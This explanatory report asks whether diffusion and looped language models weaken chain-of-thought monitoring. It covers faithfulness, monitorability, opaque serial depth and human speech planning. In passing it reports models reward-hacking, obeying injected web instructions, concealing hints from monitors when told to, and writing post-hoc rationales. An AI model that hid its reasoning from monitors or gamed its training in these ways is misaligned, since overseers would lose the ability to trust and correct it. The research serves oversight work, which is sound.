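# Do models that plan whole outputs at once undermine reasoning transparency?

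## Writing left to right, drafting all at once, and what counts as transparent reasoning

A language model generates text by computing how probable each possible word is at a given position. The large models behind chatbots and coding assistants usually write out intermediate steps before answering, such as the working for a sum or an explanation of which software file looks faulty and why. Researchers call these steps the chain of thought, or the model's written reasoning. Models that produce them can solve harder problems than models that answer straight away.

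Written reasoning has since also become a way to supervise models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that typically one AI agent reviews another's actions together with the reasoning text in which it plans them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats the ability to monitor models as a core pillar of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to go ahead with), and so far the company has relied partly on written reasoning for this monitoring. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), reading this text has caught models exploiting flaws in their training or obeying malicious instructions planted in a web page, because they often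 say so in plain words such as "Let's hack".

A model's written reasoning need not come before its answer or produce it, though readers tend to assume it does both. Diffusion models draft every part of an output together, so the last line can be final while the first is still blank. Models that write from left to right cannot print their last line early, but their internal state may already favour one ending. If the answer was there before the steps were written, the steps may still show how the model reached it, or they may have played no part.

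### One token at a time

Models process text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, numerals and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these numbers, and the intermediate values are the model's activations. The top layer's output gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A left-to-right model (the technical name is autoregressive) uses those probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs again. The probability of a whole text x with L tokens is therefore a product, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write as

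$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

The superscripts are positions, so x² is the second token, and the bar means "given". For the three-token output "It is 42", if the model gives "It" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "is" 0.8 after "It", and "42" 0.9 after "It is", the whole output has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Any distribution over texts can be written as a product like this, so the formula by itself restricts very little. The restriction comes from how the model generates text, because it draws the tokens in that order and never changes one afterward. This doesn't restrict what the activations hold in the meantime. When the model picks "It", they may already contain a pattern that makes "42" nearly certain two tokens later.

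Korbak and colleagues base their case for reading a model's reasoning on a limit to how much it can compute internally. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, information travels upwards through the layers. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only through a token that the model writes and then reads. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory, so tasks that need such a chain require the model to think out loud. On easier tasks, thinking out loud is only what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity, a tendency that training could weaken. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, transparency isn't guaranteed, since the tokens could in principle carry private meanings, and an incriminating thought might be short enough to need no writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of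 Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a measure of how long a chain can get without passing through anything human-readable, and bounds it for different designs.

### Drafting a whole canvas

Diffusion models drop the fixed order. The best-studied open example is LLaDA, the model that Nie and colleagues introduced, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Its training is a game of filling in blanks. The program takes a text, draws a number t between 0 and 1, and replaces each token by a mask with probability t. The network then predicts the missing tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap, and training minimises

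$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{masked}} \log p(x^i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where x_t is the text with its gaps. The sum penalises low probability on the right token. A lightly masked text has few gaps and would count for little, and the division by t makes up for that. Because t ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, the network learns to fill one gap in a finished page and also to start from a blank one.

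Generation runs the game from the blank end:

1. The user sets an output length, and the program lays out that many masks after the prompt. This block of positions is the canvas.
2. The network makes one pass over the canvas and computes probabilities for all masked positions together. The probability of the likeliest token at a position is the model's confidence there.
3. The program fills every gap with its likeliest token, then masks the least confident of these again. When the clock moves from time t to an earlier time s, a share s/t of the new tokens goes back under masks.
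4. The network makes another pass, now with the surviving tokens in view, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain.

A model can fill a canvas of eight tokens in four passes, called denoising steps, as the time variable falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. It re-masks six of its eight predictions after the first step, four of six after the second, and two of four after the third. Each step therefore fixes two tokens permanently.

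In the underlying theory, the program should choose at random which tokens to mask again. Nie and colleagues instead used the low-confidence rule from image generation because it works better. Under this rule, the model's confidence determines the order in which tokens are filled in, whereas in a left-to-right model that order is fixed.

LLaDA can also divide its output into blocks and finish them from left to right, running diffusion only within each block. An answer in the last block then cannot become final until the earlier blocks are complete. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines DiffusionGemma, a Google model that starts from random tokens instead of masks and can still replace any of them while it works on the canvas.

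To illustrate the masked procedure, suppose a model has to complete two lines of arithmetic with three numbers missing. For 2 + 3 + 4, the canvas is "2 + 3 = ▢, ▢ + 4 = ▢". For (17 + 25) × 38, it is "17 + 25 = ▢, ▢ × 38 = ▢". Each number is a single token, and the program keeps one token per step. The confidences below are invented, and bold marks the token the program keeps.

| Problem | Gap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
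|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 + 4 | first sum | 5 (0.90) | 5 (0.95) | **5 (0.99)** |
| | number carried over | 5 (0.86) | **5 (0.97)** | final |
| | answer | **9 (0.98)** | final | final |
| (17 + 25) × 38 | first sum | **42 (0.91)** | final | final |
| | number carried over | 42 (0.84) | **42 (0.98)** | final |
| | answer | 1,546 (0.22) | 1,586 (0.37) | **1,596 (0.83)** |

In the easy problem, the network fills in the answer, 9, in the first round, even though it comes at the very end of the output. It then writes the working with the 9 already visible, and someone who sees only the finished text could not tell. In the hard problem, by contrast, the answer starts at a confidence of 0.22, is masked again twice, and changes each time. The correct product becomes the network's top choice only once both 42s are on the canvas.

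The table also distinguishes stabilisation, the point after which the model's best guess for a position no longer changes, from commitment, the point after which the token stays on the canvas for good. In the easy problem, the first sum stabilises at 5 in step 1 but commits only in step 3. The early 9 therefore does not prove that the model skipped the addition, because a single pass runs through dozens of layers, and the 5 may well have come before the 9 within them. The order of commitment shows where the model was confident, but it is weak evidence about the order of computation inside a pass.

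LLaDA's behaviour on real problems resembles the invented table. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave it arithmetic problems whose numbers it first had to find in a long passage of filler. It wrote on a canvas of 256 tokens, keeping one token per step. On average, the complete answer was on the canvas by step 10 for problems of the form X + Y + Z, and by step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. The template asked for the answer at the top of the output, though, so these figures do not show the model writing the last line before the rest. The model also solved only 1 of the 109 hardest problems, so the long delay there mostly reflects low confidence in wrong answers.

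### What a model can settle early, and how

A model can settle part of an output before it settles the steps that lead up to it. This is easiest to see when the model drafts on a canvas, because its guesses at every denoising step are probabilities over ordinary tokens, and whoever runs the model can save them.

A left-to-right model leaves no such record. While it writes the first line of a couplet, its activations may already encode the rhyme word for the second, and that word may shape everything in between. This counts as advance planning only if the early representation influences the text, rather than merely correlating with the later word. An investigator can look for a hidden plan by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. To show that the plan affects the text, the investigator must also change the activations and check whether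 the text changes.

Other designs increase the amount of hidden computation before each token. Looped models pass their activations through the same stack of layers several times before emitting a token, so a model with L layers and T loops has an effective depth of L × T. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance with 48 layers and four loops, or 192 effective layers. Looping doesn't change the order of writing, and the extra computation need not concern later text. But it lets a model work out more between one written token and the next, so a step that used to take a line of text may take none. A looped model can also plan ahead in its activations.

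Either way, much of what a model settles early is the form of its answer, such as its length, layout, rhyme or heading. In LLaDA's training data, for example, short responses are padded with end-of-text tokens, which the model learns to predict like any others and the program later removes. If the model commits to those tokens at an early step, the length of the response is settled while its content may still be undecided.

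The conclusion is whatever the reasoning is supposed to establish, such as a number, a diagnosis or a verdict. A rough test for whether something written early is part of the conclusion or only form is whether it would have to change if the right answer were different. With a different total, "Therefore the total is" could stay at the foot of the canvas, but "1,596" would have to change. Some cases are harder to classify. An outline with four objections to a proposal and one argument in its favour looks like layout but reveals the verdict, and in a riddle, the rhyme word may be the solution.

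Settling the form of an output early does not count against written reasoning, since someone can know that a proof will fill a page and still have to work through it. Settling the conclusion early is more serious, because the steps printed before it may then be a post-hoc rationale, text that supports an answer already chosen. Or the steps may be load-bearing, meaning that changing them would change the answer. In masked diffusion, the order in which tokens commit partly determines which is true. Once the 9 in the easy problem commits, no token that commits later can alter it, so the working on the finished canvas cannot have been load-bearing in the ordinary sense, although the model's provisional guesses for that working may have been. A left-to-right model with a hidden plan is harder to judge, because its plan can change until the answer is written, and the steps in between might confirm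 or overturn it.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

How useful written reasoning is for oversight depends on two properties that researchers long treated as one. The first, faithfulness, is the degree to which the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, requires that the steps be sound, that the answer causally depend on them, and that they disclose all the causes that mattered. By that standard, an accurate record of mistaken reasoning is unfaithful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) leaves out soundness and requires only an accurate description of the internal computation, which fits the present question better. Nobody can observe that match directly, so the paper measures it through behaviour. A second model reads the answer and the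 reasoning for one question and predicts the first model's answer to a similar one. Reasoning that states what caused the answer should improve the prediction.

Monitorability is how well a reader can infer specified properties of a model's behaviour from its output, such as whether it cheated on a test. (AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more widely, for everything an overseer can learn from actions, outputs and other evidence.) *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents it as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and breaks it into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have a judge model rate each from 0 to 4, then take the geometric mean. Complete reasoning (4) in barely readable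 prose (1) therefore scores 2, and a zero on either gives zero overall. A reader can still misjudge a text that is complete and clear.

The two properties often fail together. Barez and colleagues describe experiments where the prompt contained a suggested answer. Models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote a derivation that led to it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in only about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. A derivation that doesn't mention the suggestion omits the real cause of the answer, so a monitor can't find that cause by reading it.

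Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, or monitorable without being faithful, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a case of each in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one, a model with 14 billion parameters analysed computer code for security holes. The team found a direction in its activations that went with the written step "this is a vulnerability" and neutralised it. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, so the written step had at least some connection to what produced the answer. Then a jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference solution, but they matched the human grades only 42 per cent of the time. Grading everything "correct" would have matched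 53 per cent. In one case all three accepted a confident explanation that null characters overflowed a buffer, which cannot happen in the way the model described. A human expert with the same material agreed much more closely with the other human grades, so the problem was how the jury read the material.

The evidence for faithfulness in that case is thin. The margin over random directions is modest, and Li and colleagues call the result causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, not a validation of it. The jury's task was also hard, because judging whether a security analysis is right takes more than noticing that a model intends to cheat.

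The reverse case used factual questions with a false hint from a supposed expert. A monitor correctly identified whether the answer had followed the hint in all 22 cases of a balanced set. Seven attempts to find a compact site in the network through which the hint acted all failed, and nothing else established that the reasoning described the real computation. So the behaviour was perfectly monitorable, but faithfulness remained unknown. However, all the swayed answers were wrong and all the others were right, so a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

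Early settlement has different implications for faithfulness and monitorability. Suppose an output's answer commits before most of the reasoning displayed ahead of it, and that reasoning says "the professor recommends C, so C". The reasoning misrepresents the sequence of events, but a monitor looking for undue deference would still catch it at once. A record of when tokens commit is therefore evidence about faithfulness, but assessing monitorability requires testing a monitor.

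Wang and colleagues did that for looped models. They present the correct answer as the user's guess and compare success rates with and without it. If the guess lifts the success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, at least half of the successes must be due to it. If a monitor then finds the guess credited in only a quarter of the successful responses, the score is 0.25 / 0.5, or 50 per cent. When they told the models to conceal the guess, doubling the loops of a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model from four to eight cut the score from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic problems and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science. The score fell less on engineering, and there was no such decline on the other five tasks. Some of the fall may not be due to concealment, since in a few responses the deeper model seems to have worked out the answer itself and used the guess only as a check. Wang and colleagues found no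 systematic difference in monitorability between looped models and ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

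## Theory: how much can be settled before anything is written

A finished text cannot show whether its reasoning or its answer came first, because both orders can produce the same texts with the same probabilities. But a model cannot always settle the answer first, because some answers take so long to compute that it has to write down intermediate results on the way.

### The same text in either order

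Write q for a question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability that a model produces both is

$$p(r,a\mid q)=p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)=p(a\mid q)\,p(r\mid q,a)$$

The middle expression describes a writer who reasons and then answers. The one on the right describes a writer who picks the answer and then composes reasoning to go with it. Suppose the question is whether 91 is a prime number, and only three texts are possible (the probabilities are invented):

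| Reasoning and answer | Reasoning first | Answer first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "91 = 7 × 13", so no | 0.6 × 1 | 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.6 |
| "2, 3 and 5 don't divide 91", but no | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.2 |
| "2, 3 and 5 don't divide 91", so yes | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 | 0.2 |

A million samples from each writer would look alike. The answer-first writer doesn't even need to write worse reasoning. By Bayes' rule, which *RAVR* (2025) writes out for language models,

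$$p(r\mid q,a)=\frac{p(a\mid q,r)\,p(r\mid q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

so fixing the answer makes the reasoning that leads to it more likely. Once the answer is "no", the factorisation 7 × 13 rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

Real models may not match this ideal. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies an answer-first procedure, in which a model receives a question and a fixed response, then writes the reasoning. It proposes ways to measure how much seeing the answer affects the reasoning's wording, course and probabilities. So reasoning written after the answer may show traces of that order, but reasoning without such traces could still have been written before or after the answer.

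To learn whether a model chose its answer before or after reasoning, an investigator needs evidence from before the text was finished. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to get it for multiple-choice medical questions. The procedure cuts off a model's reasoning after each step, appends "The answer is (" and reads the probability of each option. If the model had chosen first and justified later, the option it eventually prints should already have a high probability before any reasoning. In the model tested, which had learned from another model's reasoning, it did not.

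The equation also leaves out how hard each factor is to compute. The answer-first writer needs p(a | q), which is a sum over every possible line of reasoning:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

In the example, this gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A real problem has far too many possible texts to add up, so the model needs a shortcut. In a related result, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, found a small but very consistent difference between learning to predict text forwards and backwards, although in principle the direction should not matter. They explain the difference partly by computational complexity. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, even though both directions describe the same equation.

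### When the steps have to be written down

Whether a model can work out the answer before writing anything therefore depends on how much it can compute in one pass. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of steps too long for one pass has to go through the text, however many tokens the model has already written. Computation at a later token can use results from an earlier position, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. Even after a thousand tokens, any hidden result is therefore at most one pass away from visible text. The model can recompute a plan at every token, but can't keep extending it without going through the text.

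A repeated lookup shows how this works. Take a table that sends each digit to another:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 7 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Starting at 3, eight lookups give 0, 7, 5, 8, 6, 1, 4 and 2, and each lookup needs the previous result. If a network can do only four lookups in a pass, it can't reach the 2 in one pass this way, but it can write down the 8 it reaches halfway and continue from there. The final result then depends on the written 8, since a different digit in its place would change the results that follow.

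A task that looks like a long chain of steps can still have a short solution, which matters for any experiment built on such a task. With repeated lookups, the network could first work out where every digit goes after two lookups, then combine that table with itself to get four, and again to get eight. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 lookups.

The trick fails when the state is too large to tabulate. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight fixed rules determine a cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. With 100 cells, a table of all possible rows would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Rule 110 belongs to a family called P-complete problems. Ordinary computers solve these quickly, but complexity theorists believe, though nobody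 has proved, that no amount of parallel hardware can shorten the work much. Liu and colleagues also stress that this limit concerns the general case, so many particular instances may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may need far fewer steps.

### Measuring the longest hidden computation

Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind turn the argument into a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit, a diagram in which simple operations (gates) feed into one another. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, say, or apply a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest reasonable circuit that computes the same thing:

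$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\,\text{in}\,C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here C ranges over circuits that compute f, and P over the paths in each. Each circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without that limit, a huge lookup table would make every network look shallow.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between consecutive points that a person can read, such as the prompt and each written token.

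Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is one such circuit. The calculation counts the gates along every path from one readable point to the next. Since a gate takes at most two inputs, summing n numbers means adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, which requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

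Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 9 for a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which adds 2 to the depth. The second layer adds 4 because it multiplies, sums four numbers in two rounds and applies the function again. The output adds the last 3 because it multiplies and then sums four numbers in two rounds.

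For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the same accounting gives a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. This is 4,490 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, reaches 11,662. These figures are upper limits on what a model could do out of sight, and it may not be able to use all this depth for reasoning. They are also not counts of reasoning steps, because a single layer of the small model uses about 170 gates, many of them for adding up long lists of numbers.

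The design of a model affects the cap much more than its size does:

| Design | What carries results forward | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right transformer | Written tokens | One pass |
| Looped transformer | Activations within each loop, then tokens | One pass through the stack, times the number of loops |
| Latent reasoning | Activations fed back as input | One pass, times the number of hidden steps |
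| Diffusion with tokens only | Tokens on the canvas | One denoising step |
| Opaque memory kept between queries | Stored activations | No fixed limit |

The row for diffusion assumes that a half-finished canvas counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it should, because training teaches the network to output natural language at every step. But they note that readable states don't explain why the model moved from one to the next. If the canvas contains "The answer is 8" at one step and "The answer is 7" at the next, the reader can see that the model changed its best guess but not why. In left-to-right reasoning, the text often gives the reason too. Two models with the same opaque serial depth can therefore differ a lot in how much their intermediate text explains.

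### Which states count as readable

The number depends heavily on what one marks as readable, and the original definition leaves that to the user. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed standard. They stop the count only at what they call natural-language-rooted nodes, and a node has to meet several conditions:

- The model's original training taught it to produce human-understandable material there. Code and images count as well as prose.
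- The node can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few with assigned meanings, such as an end-of-text marker.
- The developers have not changed the model so that it treats these tokens as a different kind of data.

They add that, as a consequence, training must not send error signals back through the node from later computation. Those signals would adjust the node's contents to suit the next layer, regardless of what the words mean to a person.

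This standard rules out several designs that might otherwise pass as written reasoning. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final activations straight back in as the next input. Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens that correspond to no human words, and other methods blend several candidate words into a single input. The standard also excludes a model that translates its activations into ordinary-looking sentences and back, because the sentences would only encode the activations.

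Masked diffusion models like LLaDA meet Sheffield and colleagues' main definition, since only tokens pass from one denoising step to the next. DiffusionGemma does not, because it also passes continuous values between steps. Sheffield and colleagues still suspect that even token-only diffusion will be harder to follow than left-to-right reasoning, because a model that writes thousands of tokens at once can spread its working in ways people struggle to track. They considered limiting how many tokens a readable step may produce, which would have excluded token-only diffusion, but left that limit out of the main definition.

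Ordinary later training, such as rewarding a model for correct answers, penalising long reasoning or training it on another model's outputs, doesn't change the measured depth, even if the reasoning turns into gibberish. Despite this apparently serious defect in a measure meant to support monitoring, Sheffield and colleagues chose it so that a developer can work out the depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned use. Legibility is harder to define and is only known after training. Requiring clean English could also push companies to train directly on how the reasoning looks, which might make it a less accurate account of how the model reaches its answers.

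Their version allows more powerful gates, so its numbers come out lower. For Gemma 3 1B at full length they calculate at most 1,954, against 4,490 under the earlier rules. Depths are therefore comparable only within one set of rules. For an ordinary transformer they give the approximation

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17)$$

with L layers, a width of d numbers per token and a text of S tokens. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only one gate per layer.

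The measure is misleading for some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small normalisation many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. These operations can't hide reasoning, because each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Its unusual attention mechanism adds real depth, which they find somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from extra layers. They offer the measure as an imperfect proxy, to use alongside direct tests of monitorability.

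### What extra denoising steps can do

A diffusion model's total computation can be long over many denoising steps, even though the hidden computation within each step is short. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Svete and Sabharwal (2025) worked out which problems such a model could solve if its parameters were ideal. In their version, one component picks the positions to fill and another fills them. The model may also revise tokens it has already placed.

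Diffusion models have been proved equivalent to padded looped transformers, which are looped models whose input is extended with blank tokens for scratch work. Each denoising step corresponds to one loop. The looped model keeps its intermediate results in activations, but the diffusion model has to write them on the canvas as tokens. Because tokens hold less than activations, the diffusion model may need a canvas larger by a factor of the network's width. Writing these results as tokens would not make the reasoning transparent, because the tokens would encode activations and nobody could read them as reasoning.

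Parallel steps save work when a problem splits into independent parts. Take

$$((3+5)\times(2+4))-((7-1)\times(9-2))$$

A diffusion model could fill in 8, 6, 6 and 7 together, then 48 and 42, then the answer, 6. It would produce seven results in three steps, whereas a left-to-right model would write them one at a time. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) proves the general version: a diffusion model can carry out a circuit of depth d in d steps, with a place on the canvas for every gate. If the model may also erase or replace tokens, it can reuse space and work with a smaller canvas. The finished text then no longer contains the overwritten results, although the answer depended on them.

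How much a diffusion model can work out this way depends on the number of steps. Svete and Sabharwal show that if the number is fixed, however long the input, the model can't in general tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can solve this and also follow a set of objects through a long series of swaps. Following the swaps is the repeated lookup with its shortcut, and a left-to-right model would need written steps in proportion to the number of swaps. Diffusion helps little with Rule 110 and other P-complete problems, assuming the usual conjecture is right. Left-to-right models solve those more efficiently because they can reuse earlier calculations that a diffusion model must repeat at every step.

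Being able to fill positions in any order does not by itself make a model more powerful. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared diffusion models that write one token per step in any order with otherwise similar left-to-right models. With a few extra layers, a left-to-right model could reproduce the any-order process by writing each token together with the position where it belonged.

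Liu and colleagues prove that even infinitely many denoising steps add only a constant amount of serial computation when a model refines an output of fixed size, such as a single answer token, with no room for intermediate work. This is compatible with the positive results, which all rely on a canvas that grows with the problem. Together, the results suggest that repeatedly refining the answer doesn't help much, and that a diffusion model has to use the rest of its canvas to work out a hard problem.

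Another theorem by Svete and Sabharwal connects this result to the two orders of writing. Suppose a diffusion model fills positions in random order and predicts every missing token perfectly, whichever tokens are already filled in. Sometimes it will have to fill in the answer first, from the question alone. It must therefore compute p(a | q) in one pass, so it can only handle problems that are easy enough to solve in one pass. To solve harder problems, a model has to choose its order and write the answer after the working. LLaDA, for example, chooses by first filling in the tokens it is most confident about.

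### Fluent text is cheaper than correct text

Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) find a similar split by a different argument in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*. When a diffusion model fills several positions in one step, it picks each token independently of the others chosen in that step. If "north wind" and "south coast" are equally good endings for a sentence, the model may produce "north coast", which is wrong even though each word is plausible in its position.

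Such slips hardly affect the average quality of the tokens. Feng and colleagues proved that for simple languages, where each word depends only on the few before it, the number of steps needed for nearly optimal fluency does not grow with the length of the text. But a chain of reasoning fails if any link is wrong. They also showed that, for at least one simple artificial language, more than half of the outputs will contain an error unless the number of steps grows in proportion to the length.

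Their experiments fit the theory. A small diffusion model matched the fluency of GPT-2 Medium, an older left-to-right model of similar size, on texts of 1,024 tokens with only 32 steps. On grade-school mathematics, a different diffusion model, with 1.1 billion parameters, became much less accurate once it used fewer steps than tokens. Both models were small, and the proofs assume that positions are filled at random, a restriction that Svete and Sabharwal remove. So correct reasoning need not always take one step per token. Still, the results make it plausible that a diffusion model could settle the general shape of a response long before it has a correct conclusion.

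### A prediction to test

The theory predicts that a model can settle an answer early if the computation fits into a single pass, but can't reliably do so if it takes a long series of steps. In the easy case, a left-to-right model may have the answer in its activations before it writes the first word of its reasoning, and a diffusion model may have it after one denoising step. If the problem needs more than one pass, the model has to write intermediate results first. In LLaDA, those results also have to stay unmasked, because the next pass can't read a guess that has been masked again. Changing the intermediate results should then change the answer.

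This limit applies only to correct answers. A model can guess immediately, and on a yes-or-no question its guess will be correct about half the time, so a fair test has to check whether early answers are correct more often than guesses would be. It also has to rule out memorized answers and shortcuts like the one for the lookup table. An early correct answer to a problem that seems hard may only mean the problem was easier than it looked.

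The theory also limits only what a model can settle early, and doesn't imply that it will settle easy answers early. With thousands of gates available in a pass, nobody can tell from the depth alone which everyday questions count as easy. Even when intermediate results have to be on the page, they may not mean what they seem to, as the encoded canvas shows.

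## Experiments on how people plan speech and explain their choices

People also produce language one word after another, and since the nineteenth century psychologists have wondered how much of a sentence a speaker has planned before saying the first word. They time how long speakers take to start talking, track their eyes and collect their mistakes, because they can't save a half-finished plan the way a researcher can save a diffusion model's canvas. Other experiments test whether the reasons people give for a choice are the ones that led to it, which is close to the question of faithfulness.

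### Whole thoughts or one idea at a time

The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt held that a speaker starts with a complete thought, such as that a thief is stealing a painting, and forms the sentence by dividing the thought into thief, stealing and painting and putting these in order. The linguist Hermann Paul, at least as psychologists usually present him, thought that speakers build sentences from the parts. Ideas come to mind one after another, and each adds its word to the sentence. On this view, a speaker can say "the thief" while thinking only of the thief.

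In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), the psychologist Karl Lashley argued against a cruder form of the piecemeal view, the theory that each word or movement simply triggers the next. In such a chain, later words can't affect earlier ones, but slips of the tongue show that they do. One of his examples was "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen". The speaker who says "queer" is using a sound from "queen", which was due two words later, so part of that word must already have been active. This refutes the simple chain but doesn't prove Wundt right, because a speaker can have one later word in mind without having the complete thought.

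### From message to sound

The old dispute became easier to study once researchers stopped treating planning as a single process. Wheeldon and Konopka (2023), in *Grammatical Encoding for Speech Production*, trace today's models of speaking to a blueprint that Willem Levelt published in 1989. It has three main stages:

1. The speaker forms a message, which holds what he or she wants to convey, including who did what to whom. It has no words and no word order yet.
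2. Grammatical encoding selects words, gives them roles such as subject and object, and puts them in order. At this point a word is only a lemma, an entry with a meaning and a grammar but no sound.
3. Phonological encoding supplies the sounds, and the speaker articulates them.

These stages have to overlap. According to *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope*, preparing a single word up to its first syllable takes 600 milliseconds on average, while Dutch speakers in conversation produce 4.23 syllables per second, or about two and a half every 600 milliseconds. Fluent speakers must therefore prepare the next words while saying the current ones. Psychologists call this incremental production. Each stage starts as soon as a piece from the previous stage is ready, and the pieces can be larger at one stage than at another.

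The speech errors Merrill Garrett collected in the 1970s suggest that speakers plan words further ahead than sounds. Speakers sometimes exchange whole words, as in "she put the oven in the cake", and sometimes exchange sounds, as when "barn door" comes out as "darn bore". In Garrett's counts, about four-fifths of word exchanges were between different phrases, and the two words usually belonged to the same part of speech. Nearly nine-tenths of sound exchanges stayed within one phrase, and the part of speech mattered little. Two items can only trade places if both are available at the same time, so speakers must sometimes have words from more than one phrase available when they plan grammar, but they rarely seem to handle the sounds of more than one phrase at once. Because errors are rare and listeners miss some of them, they are better evidence of how far ahead speakers can plan than of how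 far ahead they usually plan.

An experiment on Dutch verbs suggests that people plan sound over an even narrower span. Verbs like *opzoeken* ("look up") have a detachable particle, which comes first in the infinitive but last in the command *zoek op*. Roelofs (1998), in *Rightward incrementality in encoding simple phrasal forms in speech production*, had participants produce one of three possible utterances as quickly as they could. They were faster when all three began with the same part, but not when the shared part came second, so speakers apparently could not prepare its sound in advance and hold it until needed. Other studies have found that people prepare the sounds of a whole phrase. *Distinct Neural Processes for Memorizing Form and Meaning Within Sentences* suggests that results differ partly because the span varies with the sentence and with what else the speaker is doing.

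### What has to be ready before the first word

Smith and Wheeldon tested the grammatical stage in 1999 by timing how long people took to start a sentence. Participants saw three pictures, some of which moved up or down, and described them from left to right. One display might call for "The dog and the kite move above the house", another for "The dog moves above the kite and the house". Both sentences start with the same words and are equally complex overall, but the first phrase has two nouns in the first sentence and one in the second. Speakers took 77 milliseconds longer to start when the first phrase had two nouns. They seem to have planned that phrase before speaking, because planning only the first word or the whole sentence should have produced no difference.

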